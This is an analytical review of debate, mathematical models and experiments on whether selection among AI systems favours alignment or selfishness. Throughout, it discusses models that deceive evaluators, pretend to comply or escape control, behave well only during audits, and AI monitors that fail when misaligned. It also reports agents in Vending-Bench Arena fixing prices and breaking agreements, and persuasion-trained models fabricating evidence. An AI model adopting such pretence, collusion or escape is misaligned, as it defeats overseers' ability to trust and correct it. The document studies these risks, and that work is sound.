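Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish breeder from ecosystem scenarios, which correspond closely to domesticated and feral AI. But they think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. Boudry answered their objections on his blog, and in July PNAS published a shorter version as a letter, along with their reply. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether breeders can keep control of AI and how soon they might lose it.

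Müller and colleagues objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over how AI systems are copied, which doesn't exist for open-weight models. They added that markets can reward reaching customers quickly more than they reward safety.

Boudry replied that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and often without intending to. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish, because people want different things. If a social media company selects an AI for holding people's attention, any harm comes from the company's wish for profit, as it does when a tobacco company designs an addictive cigarette.

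This is a strong answer to the claim that scattered control amounts to blind selection. It is weaker on speed and safety, because buyers who differ in almost everything else may all want fast, cheap systems. The cigarette comparison also weakens the argument, because it implies that people can deliberately breed a harmful product, which makes smokers ill whether evolution or the tobacco company is to blame.

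Müller and colleagues warn that breeding AI for intelligence, unlike breeding cows for milk, erodes the breeder's control. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers improved them for decades, until they could easily beat any grandmaster, and they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance can only come from direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

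Chess programs show that great ability can exist without ambition, but they only choose moves on a board, so they would have no way to escape control even if they had a reason to. An agent that can write software, send messages and spend money has many ways to escape. In their PNAS reply, Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. Buyers pay for access and independence, and both make an agent harder to stop if something goes wrong.

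Boudry grants in *What Does AI Want?* that judging AI only by its behaviour carries some risk, but replies that until recently all breeders judged by outward traits. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about their genes. The precedent is less reassuring for AI, because an AI might recognise a test and behave well only until it is deployed, which a dog can't do.

**Deception.** Müller and colleagues replied that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training, and that the AI might use this leverage to gain further abilities, including reproducing with variation. Boudry thinks current language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and produce lies where a story calls for them, just as they produce declarations of love in a romance. In biology, he argues, deception helps the deceiver survive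 or reproduce, whereas a deployed model's future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He also notes that companies retrain models that seem deceptive, which puts such behaviour at a disadvantage.

Boudry may be right about a model in a single conversation, but his claim is less convincing for a lineage of agents that people select by results. Norland's software supplier copied the agents with the best savings figures, so an agent that hid late deliveries left more successors, even if it had no desire for them. And a supplier that an agent cheats still loses money if the agent was only imitating a dishonest buyer.

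Müller and colleagues want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because the possible damage from AI includes the collapse of society. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that caution also does harm when it deprives people of something useful. For example, Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of blood clots, although by his account the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he accepts that catastrophic, irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

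*Evolvable AI* also drew a comparison with COVID, asking whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while people have controlled AI throughout its existence. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew the possible routes to a pandemic beforehand and could have restricted them. Readers of Boudry's essay challenged his claim that AI is completely domesticated by citing a recent incident. Fatimah (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during an evaluation.

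The disagreement about policy is smaller than the argument suggests, because Boudry also wants to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He thinks somebody will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting down the feral ones. He argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He acknowledges that humans are an exception because they drove several large animals to extinction, but those animals had no intelligent defenders, whereas feral AI would face obedient AI. This defence requires the obedient systems to be about as capable as the feral ones, which is close to what Christiano assumed about aligned AI.

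### Training for usefulness

Boudry also draws on *The Resource Frame*, an essay by the researcher Eric Drexler (revised in January 2026) that examines what selection in machine learning acts on. Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it makes fewer errors on its tasks. Researchers also select designs, data and training methods that produce useful models. Neither process rewards a particular system for keeping itself running.

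Evolution works on whole organisms, and an animal that dies before breeding contributes nothing more to its species, whereas in training even a poor version of a model provides information about how to improve it. Many AI products also combine several models that run only for one task, so there may be no lasting individual to preserve. Drexler therefore expects AI systems to respond to tasks by default instead of pursuing aims of their own. They can imitate ambitious people because they learned from their writing, but he thinks developers can change a learned pattern more easily than a basic drive.

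Drexler still worries that selection will produce systems that are extremely good at pleasing people, with catastrophic effects on people's judgement and independence. He blames social media algorithms, which did what companies selected them to do, for addiction and polarisation. In a note, he lists profit maximisation by AI or corporate entities among the ways self-preserving behaviour could still arise. Norland's bluffing purchasing agents would be a modest example.

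Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic about competition. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, he argues that companies in a hurry to release models have strong reasons to develop better alignment tools. He cites results from Petri, an AI agent that tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery or other bad behaviour from another model in realistic conversations, which a separate model then scores. Misalignment scores fell substantially during 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that researchers finally had a measure they could use to make step-by-step improvements.

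Boudry sees this as domestication, and it is evidence against the idea that competition always favours less obedient models. But the scores don't show that competition caused the improvement. Researchers might have improved the models at least as much with less pressure to release them. Rinehart calls the company xAI "a different story altogether" and warns that the trend may not last as models become more capable. Training models to score well on one audit may also teach them to behave well only during that audit, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to meet emissions limits only during tests.

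Petri also measures how models behave, while Critch's argument is largely about what owners let them do. Better scores could give an owner a good reason to check a model less. That may be sensible if the model has improved as much as the scores indicate, but the owner will then depend more on the scores being right.

### Buyers who want less oversight

Norland's founder dropped the manager's signature to save money and wasn't looking for a disobedient agent. The founder could stop checking because the agent was obedient. The agent was fully domesticated, since the software firm still controlled every copy, but the town in the valley could still lose its water.

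Boudry and Friederich could accept all of this, since they never say that domesticated systems are harmless. Their argument is about the dispositions that AI systems acquire through selection. It gives good reason to doubt that ordinary buyers will favour agents that defy them, but it has little bearing on buyers who knowingly accept less oversight to keep up with rivals.

Control over copying is also a form of oversight, and it takes time. Suppose one software firm has people review each new version of its agent every quarter, while a competitor lets its system generate, test and release new versions every night. The competitor's engineers wrote the tests, so they are still breeders in a sense, but if they haven't looked at the tests or the results for a year, they exercise very little foresight. Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin called this *unconscious selection*, in which people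 favour certain animals without intending to create a new breed. They also say that domestication comes in degrees, so a firm could move towards feral AI without ever deciding to release a feral system.

Owners have stronger reasons to keep control of copying than to keep approving purchases. A software firm makes money by selling copies, so an agent that copied itself freely would give away the product. The copies would also use computing power that somebody has to pay for, and the firm might be liable for what they did. Norland can save money by letting an agent order parts alone, but it gains nothing from paying to run copies nobody ordered. Competition is therefore likely to weaken oversight of AI systems' actions long before it weakens control over their numbers.

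## When selection favours alignment in mathematical models

In April 2023, shortly after Dan Hendrycks argued that selection favours selfish AI systems, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a model of this. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and that he couldn't see why someone who put the chance of doom above 80 per cent hadn't built one. He wanted any such model to assume that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to assume that owners can use contracts to motivate an AI, as they do with employees, and stop investing in one that shirks.

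Several models appeared in 2026. Most of them represent the AI systems themselves, whereas models of safety races represent companies. The 2026 models were not fitted to data, so their numbers are illustrations of how a mechanism works, not forecasts. They are most useful for identifying the assumptions behind verbal arguments.

### How selection changes an average

Much of the mathematics of selection rests on the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

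Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. The second term is the effect of changes between parent and offspring. In this term, Δz is the average difference between a system and its successors, and E averages these differences over the population, weighted by the parents' fitness.

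Suppose half of all purchasing agents wait for a person's approval and have a fitness of 1.0, while the other half don't wait and have a fitness of 1.2. Average fitness is 1.1. If z is 1 for agents that wait and 0 for the rest, the covariance between fitness and z is −0.05. Dividing by average fitness gives about −0.045, so the share that waits falls from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent in one round. After ten rounds it is about 14 per cent.

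These figures assume that successors behave exactly like their parents, so the second term is zero. If owners instead restored the approval step to one in twelve successors of agents that don't wait, the two terms would cancel and the share would stay at 50 per cent.

The equation holds for any population, so Hendrycks and his critics can both accept it. It can't settle their dispute until somebody specifies what determines fitness.

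### AI systems that design their successors

By Fisher's fundamental theorem, selection never lowers average fitness when offspring are exact copies of their parents. In the example, it rises from 1.10 to about 1.11. The theorem can fail when offspring differ a lot from their parents, as they might if AI systems designed them.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors, and the process never returns to an earlier program. People can't choose what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get, and that amount is the program's fitness. The model allows for Cowen's first assumption, because people can give the most computing power to the systems that please them.

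Fitness need not rise even when people control it. If each program designs only one successor, always slightly worse than itself, people can only run the next program or stop altogether, and fitness declines towards zero.

A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descent. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while a second program and its descendants all have a fitness of 1.2. The first line is ahead after one generation, but the second overtakes it in the seventh. Harris calls a line's long-run growth rate its *lineage exponent*.

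Fitness rises to its highest reachable level under two further conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which then produces only identical copies. Developers do something similar when they keep an old model that they can redeploy. Locked copies of a good program never deteriorate, so they outgrow everything less fit. Without an upper limit, a new program may be so successful that it outnumbers all the locked copies, even though most of its own successors are useless.

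High fitness only means that people give a program a lot of computing power. Harris treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, average fitness approaches 13, so both parts must approach their maximum. Selection then produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

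The proof assumes that deception raises fitness and that a program can become more deceptive without becoming less capable. If people catch enough deceivers, deception lowers fitness and selection removes it. The theorem makes Hendrycks's claim precise, but it doesn't prove the premise that his critics dispute.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks, so that programs gain nothing by fooling a human judge, although they might still exploit flaws in the task. Norland's software supplier did roughly this when it ranked purchasing agents by savings, but agents that hid late deliveries still did well. An automatic score helps only if the programs can't influence the records used to calculate it. The tree also leaves out merging and code-sharing between programs, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard as important routes for AI evolution.

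### Selection by imperfect tests

A test can reward harmful behaviour even when no program tries to cheat. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gave each simulated model a set of "beliefs". Each belief had a true value (its effect on the world) and an alignment signal (its effect on the test score). A deceptive belief raised the score but did harm. Models with higher scores were more likely to leave offspring.

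The outcome depended mainly on how closely test scores correlated with true value. About 35 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive when there was no correlation, and none were when the correlation was perfect. Stronger selection made populations settle sooner but hardly changed the final mix of beliefs.

In another version, beliefs came from good, neutral and deceptive groups, and the deceptive beliefs scored as well on average as the good ones. When the deceptive group supplied 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, about 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the second counts every high-scoring harmful belief, including any from the neutral group. Still, selection discards low-scoring neutral beliefs and favours high-scoring beliefs equally, whether they are good or harmful.

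Eicher then tried several remedies. Evaluators who gradually got better at recognising true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but the models' scores also fell. Tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Only a combination of better evaluators, adaptive tests and random mutation reduced the share of deceptive beliefs without lowering scores, by about 9 points. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary. The simulation treats beliefs as separate items whose effects on the world add up, and no single belief can cause a disaster.

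### Alignment as insurance

Harris and Eicher show how selection can favour pretence. Lo and Zhao ask when it would favour real help, even though an AI could use the same resources to copy itself.

In the model, an aligned copy of an AI spends part of its resources on a service to people, such as public health, while a self-directed copy spends everything on replication. These terms describe behaviour, not motives, so even a perfectly obedient AI would count as self-directed if its owner told it to reinvest everything in growth.

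When an AI lineage makes the human population richer, its rivals share the benefits, so alignment can spread only if people direct some of their support to the systems that helped them.

Lo and Zhao's answer depends on shared failures. Copies in one lineage use the same weights, hardware and data centres, so one fault can disable all of them. People then choose which copies to repair. If they favour those that have been helpful, a lineage with some helpful copies is more likely to recover. Alignment is therefore a disadvantage in normal times but helps a lineage recover after a failure.

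### A simplified case

The following case simplifies Lo and Zhao's model by assuming that people repair only aligned copies and offer no other rewards. Let f be the share of a lineage's copies that are aligned and p the chance of a shared failure in each generation. In a normal generation a self-directed copy has m offspring and an aligned one has m − c, so c is the cost of alignment. After a failure every copy has a offspring through self-repair, and each aligned copy has s more through human repair. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

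(1 − p) log(m − cf) + p log(a + sf).

The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. One very bad generation can wipe out the gains of many good ones. At the best value of f, a little more alignment gains as much after failures as it loses in normal times:

ps/(a + sf) = (1 − p)c/(m − cf)

Solving for f gives

f = pm/c − (1 − p)a/s.

A negative result means that selection favours no alignment, and a result above 1 means that it favours full alignment.

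With p = 0.1, m = 2 and c = 0.5, the best aligned share is 40 per cent if the lineage can't repair itself. The table shows the advantage over ten generations that include one failure, with each lineage starting at size 1 and s set to 1.

| Aligned share | Size after ten generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 41 |
| 40% | 79 |
| 100% | 38 |

The lineage with no aligned copies has the most offspring on average (1.8 per copy per generation, compared with 1.66 for the lineage with 40 per cent aligned copies), but its first failure destroys it.

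Selection favours less alignment when an AI can repair itself. If self-repair provides a fifth as much as human repair (a/s = 0.2), the best aligned share falls to 22 per cent. Once this ratio reaches about 0.44, selection favours no alignment, even though people could still repair more than twice as much as the AI can.

The results also depend on whether copies within a lineage act independently. Lo and Zhao assume they do, so some copies can be helpful while others aren't. If all copies act alike in each generation, a lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same figures, it favours full alignment only while self-repair is below about 8 per cent of human repair. Copies of one model often behave alike, so the gentle decline from 40 to 22 per cent may be too optimistic.

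### Whom people repair, and who pays for checking

People won't always recognise which systems helped them. Suppose they repair 90 per cent of aligned copies but also 10 per cent of self-directed ones. With no self-repair, Lo and Zhao's full formula gives a best aligned share of about 29 per cent in this case. If those repair rates are 80 and 20 per cent, the share falls to 10 per cent, and it is zero when accuracy is below about 76 per cent.

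Rewards in normal times can make up for this. Selection favours full alignment if people give extra data, hardware or money to the systems they prefer, and these rewards go to aligned copies often enough to outweigh the disadvantage of being aligned. At 90 per cent accuracy in this case, the reward would have to be worth about 31 per cent of normal output. Markets already provide some of these rewards, though mainly for helping customers rather than bystanders.

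Alignment also depends on people doing the checking. In the model, checking puts the people who do it at a disadvantage, while everyone may share the benefit of better-behaved AI. If the benefit is entirely shared, those who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, and checking dies out along with the alignment it supported. If they keep some of the benefit, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it.

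This is the least realistic part of the model. People don't inherit a habit of auditing software, and a government can pay for audits out of taxes or make them compulsory. But it is hard to get anyone to pay for audits voluntarily, because a company that exposes a rival's harmful AI pays for the investigation while the public gets most of the benefit.

### Losing dependence on people

One way a lineage can stop depending on human repair is to invest in its own backups and repair systems instead of helping people. Alignment then disappears abruptly, as soon as a unit of resources produces more recovery through self-repair than through the gratitude of the people it helps.

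Growth alone can have the same effect if people have only a fixed capacity to repair AI. In the simplified case, if self-repair starts at a tenth of human repair, the aligned share is initially 31 per cent. When the AI population doubles, each copy gets half as much human repair on average, and the share falls to 22 per cent. The share reaches zero at about 4.4 times the original population, although no system has become better at repairing itself. The loss is permanent only if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures shrink the population and alignment can return.

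Even if some aligned copies survive selection, their share may be too small for people to survive. If a self-directed copy does as much harm as an aligned copy does good, and AI's influence keeps growing, more than half the copies must be aligned to keep the human population from declining. The 22 per cent in the simplified case would be far too low. AI that can't repair itself at all is less dangerous in the model, because as people decline they can repair less, so the AI population shrinks after each failure and the pressure on people eases.

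Chance can decide the outcome between these extremes. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with the same parameters. In 52 per cent of them, alignment rose far enough within ten human generations for people to keep growing in number. In one such run, five early failures held back AI while the human population grew. Another run had only one early failure, and AI expanded faster while people declined towards extinction.

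Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, with no self-repair. Selection favoured enough alignment for people to survive in only 2.4 per cent of them. The figure rose to 36 per cent when people added a reward worth a fifth of normal output, and to 99.7 per cent when Lo and Zhao shifted four of the parameter ranges in alignment's favour. These percentages depend mostly on the ranges they chose, and they warn against reading the results as probabilities.

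### Why harsher penalties can favour pretence

While people still control which systems get copied, they can restrict systems that seem self-directed, in addition to using repair and rewards. Lo and Zhao compare four strategies for a system facing such a penalty: staying self-directed, complying, pretending to comply, or escaping and copying itself where people have no control.

In the example, complying reduces growth by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one honest system in ten, whether it is compliant or openly self-directed. The table gives each strategy's growth as a percentage of what a self-directed system would achieve without penalties.

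| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| 30% | 73 | 87 | 85 | 80 |
| 90% | 19 | 82 | 85 | 80 |

Real compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A smaller penalty is less of a disadvantage than complying. With a larger one, compliant systems are harmed so much when evaluators misjudge them that pretending to comply becomes the better strategy.

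Better evaluation helps more than harsher punishment here. If evaluators misjudged only one system in twenty, selection would favour compliance at any penalty above about 11 per cent. But no penalty would work if pretending put a system at less of a disadvantage than complying did. The upper limit also depends on the assumption that evaluators never catch a pretender or an escaped system. If they caught some, a harsher penalty would hurt those systems too.

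Alignment that people impose in this way may not outlast their control. Suppose helping people reduces a system's growth by 5 per cent, failures are rare, and people stop favouring helpful systems. After 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao equate with about one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

Selection can be much slower when people still favour helpful systems. In three simulated cases of this kind, the population typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to approach its final aligned share. Companies redesign their systems far more often, so unless AI generations become much shorter, companies' choices could matter more than the share selection would eventually favour.

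### How large a sanction must be

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory and also concludes that AI's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them at most the share that their cooperation adds to its output. If people need 20 per cent to live as well as they did before AI, a voluntary bargain can protect them when their cooperation adds 30 per cent, but not when it adds only 10 per cent, unless they can impose large losses on the AI.

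People must therefore add more than they need to receive, so being useful is not enough. Even then, they may get less than they need, because an AI with a strong bargaining position has to offer them little more than they would have if negotiations failed. The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition. Mohseni assumes that capable AI will become independent of people and harder for them to damage, but acknowledges that the model doesn't prove this.

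The paper also covers selection among AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave some resources to people, and misaligned ones leave none. Misaligned variants spread if the expected sanction (the chance of detection times the fraction of resources lost) is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up.

Suppose aligned variants leave 20 per cent of their resources to people. If monitors catch half the misaligned variants and take 30 per cent of the resources of those they catch, the expected sanction is 15 per cent. That is less than aligned variants give up, so misalignment spreads. If the monitors catch 80 per cent, the expected sanction is 24 per cent and misalignment dies out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as more of them are misaligned. In the 80 per cent case, misalignment then takes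 over once it passes about 17 per cent of the population.

Mohseni counts retirement by developers and abandonment by customers as sanctions, so the result quantifies Boudry and Friederich's argument about human breeders. Deleting a misaligned variant takes away all its resources, so a company that deletes every one it catches would need to catch only slightly more than 20 per cent of them. Sceptics of the breeder argument can reply that the most capable variants are the hardest to catch.

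The result also depends on the assumption about how variants spread. That assumption fits an AI that buys its own computing power, but a software company copies whichever agent earns it the most money, which may be one that gives customers more.

### Whether prices can discipline an AI

Cowen also assumed that owners could control AI through contracts. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether market prices would restrain AI in firms whose owners can't control it this way. In the model, each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task.

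When many agents neglect useful work, firms need fewer employees and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then adds more to profit, which gives agents some reason to return to it. But neglect also raises the risk of an accident that would reduce every firm's profits without reducing the agents' scores, so useful work becomes less attractive as the risk grows.

The second effect can be strong enough that the same economy has more than one possible outcome. In one of Pinter's examples, agents may divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. If they expect little diversion, profits look safe and they mostly do useful work, while if they expect a lot, an accident looks likely and they concentrate on their scores. The middle outcome is unstable because small errors in what agents expect push the economy away from it.

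Competition can also lead owners to install too much AI. In the basic model, each owner ignores how its expansion raises wages and the risk of an accident for everyone, so a small coordinated cut in capacity can make people better off. With two industries, the result may be reversed, because expanding AI in one industry can raise the price of the other's product and draw the other industry's agents back to useful work. Checking agents more carefully isn't always enough. When all firms do it, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. Moving money from new capacity into checking can work better.

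Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values to get a rough idea of the problem's likely size. All twelve of their central assessments gave a single outcome, with relatively little diversion. AI systems' opinions about how AI systems would behave are a poor substitute for measuring how much capacity agents really divert. Pinter also keeps the agents' objective fixed, so selection can't make them more or less inclined to neglect their work. Ely and Szentes (2025) and Chassang (2026) have built models in which selection does act on the objective.

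## Experiments on models trained or set to compete

In Harris's model, selection makes programs more deceptive only if deception raises their fitness, and the proof assumes that it does. Experiments with language models can test that assumption. Some researchers train a model on the outputs that win over an audience and count its false statements before and after training. Others put several AI agents into a simulated workplace or market and study what they do to each other.

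### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by the Stanford researchers Batu El and James Zou, reports the best-known training experiment. El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.

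Training worked as follows:

1. The model writes two versions of a text for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles.
2. Twenty simulated people read both versions and choose one. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays all twenty from short character sketches, one of which describes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The model trains on the version that most of them chose, including the reasoning that led to it. This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the audience thought of each version.

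El and Zou then gave the models 1,024 new items per task and used an AI judge, GPT-4o, to check the texts they wrote for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of texts GPT-4o flagged.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
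| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rows show an increase. In the tenth, Llama's disinformation in posts fell from about 80 posts in 1,024 to 57. The paper emphasises relative increases, which sound much more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's disinformation in posts rose by 189 per cent with text feedback, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Its sales misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent with rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches to 15. Small rates can still matter at scale. If a company's model changed as Qwen did, a million sales pitches would include about 5,000 more misleading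 ones.

The results unevenly support the title's suggestion that models win by giving up honesty. Qwen became less honest after rejection fine-tuning but not noticeably more persuasive, since its pitches beat those of the untrained model in only 50.08 per cent of comparisons. Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures. The abstract makes the pattern look neater by combining results from different models and methods. For example, it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in elections with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

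The judge's test for disinformation was also narrow, as it checked only whether a text contained numbers that were missing from the source. A post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80 failed the test, but a false accusation without any numbers would have passed. El and Zou compared the judge with human labels on 20 texts for each harm. The two agreed on 18 of the 20 for every harm except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16. A sample this small can't rule out a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, which is as high as Qwen's whole starting rate for sales. But false alarms would probably inflate the figures both before and after training, so they wouldn't easily explain an increase.

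El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, populist language and sales misrepresentation again increased, disinformation in campaign statements didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The findings on populist language and sales misrepresentation are therefore more robust than the other two.

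They also checked the simulated audience against real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same share as in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulation predicts which sales pitches people like, but it doesn't show that people like misleading ones, because the judge flagged only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches, so perhaps one of the 49 was misleading. The participants also never received a product, so they couldn't return it or leave a bad review.

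This experiment tests the models' dispositions, one of the four places where drift can occur. The instructions asked for faithful texts throughout, but training still changed what the models tended to write.

### Persuasion training without rivals

The competitors in El and Zou's training were two drafts by the same model, so the harm may come from training for persuasion rather than from competition. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect without a rival, which they describe in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence for each case. Another model played a juror and reported after each of three exchanges how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how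 much that probability rose.

The smaller model raised a stubborn juror's probability, which started at 10 per cent, by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Invented evidence increased from about one claim per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more facts when they played house sellers and nutritionists, roles they had not practised.

Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with more convictions, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. Not every fabrication was a deliberate lie. As training continued, the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial.

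Wei and colleagues then reduced the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic that an AI judge found. This cut such tactics by more than half, but the smaller model's persuasiveness rose by only 27 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent without the penalty. This large difference is a rare measurement of something like the overhead of alignment. Training on honest examples from a stronger model reduced the overhead, with the larger model's persuasiveness rising by 49 per cent under the penalty instead of 26 per cent. The same judge set the penalties and counted the tactics, so the models may partly have learned to avoid detection.

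Like El and Zou's experiment, this one tests dispositions. It also suggests that competition could affect whether a firm adds the penalty, since a firm with rivals may decide that it can't accept the weaker sales pitches that a firm without rivals could. Neither experiment includes an owner who has to make that choice.

### AI agents that run competing businesses

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, typically has four AI agents run competing vending machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year, each starting with $500. The agents set prices, order stock, watch one another's prices and exchange private emails. Each agent's score is its profit.

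*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. One of the researchers works at Andon Labs. An AI judge classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. By this method, 12.6 per cent of the emails were misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to coordinate retail prices. With judges built on two other companies' models, the figures were 11.5 and 10.4 per cent. Every run contained some misaligned emails.

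About a fifth of the misaligned emails (roughly 70) involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 used the name Charlie Downs to write to a competitor and suggested that they all charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, but many of these may have been mistakes. The judge could read summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and found no explicit deceptive intent in any of them. Many concerned past payments, which the agents could have checked in their bank records. However, the summaries leave out part of the reasoning, and they showed deliberate misrepresentation in 69 emails that looked innocent.

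An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. This fits Critch's view that conduct depends on the conditions agents face as well as on the agents themselves. But the odds of misalignment fell by about 10 per cent with every 30 simulated days, so the businesses didn't race to the bottom over the year. More capable models behaved no better or worse than less capable ones.

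The study can't show that competition caused the misconduct, because Li and colleagues compared the models' profits with and without rivals but not their honesty. Average profit fell from $3,076 to $1,447 when models had to compete. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena, but some increase is inevitable because collusion needs a partner. It also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, which makes their conduct a weaker guide to what they would do in a real shop.

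GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in a round in July 2026. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Vending Times counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi, so the model that broke the most agreements didn't win. One round is too little to show whether breaking agreements increases profits. But rivalry sometimes protects customers, because a cartel can't keep prices high if its members undercut each other.

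The Arena mainly tests the drift that can come from instructions. In the runs that Li and colleagues studied, each agent was instructed to run its business profitably, with no mention of deception or collusion. An agent that fixes prices may therefore be serving its owner quite well. The runs also test the system as a whole, since prices that suit each business can leave customers worse off. They don't show whether the same agents would have obeyed an owner who forbade price-fixing.

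### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Well-behaved agents can also produce a bad result together without competing. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would therefore cost at least $1,445 per patient.

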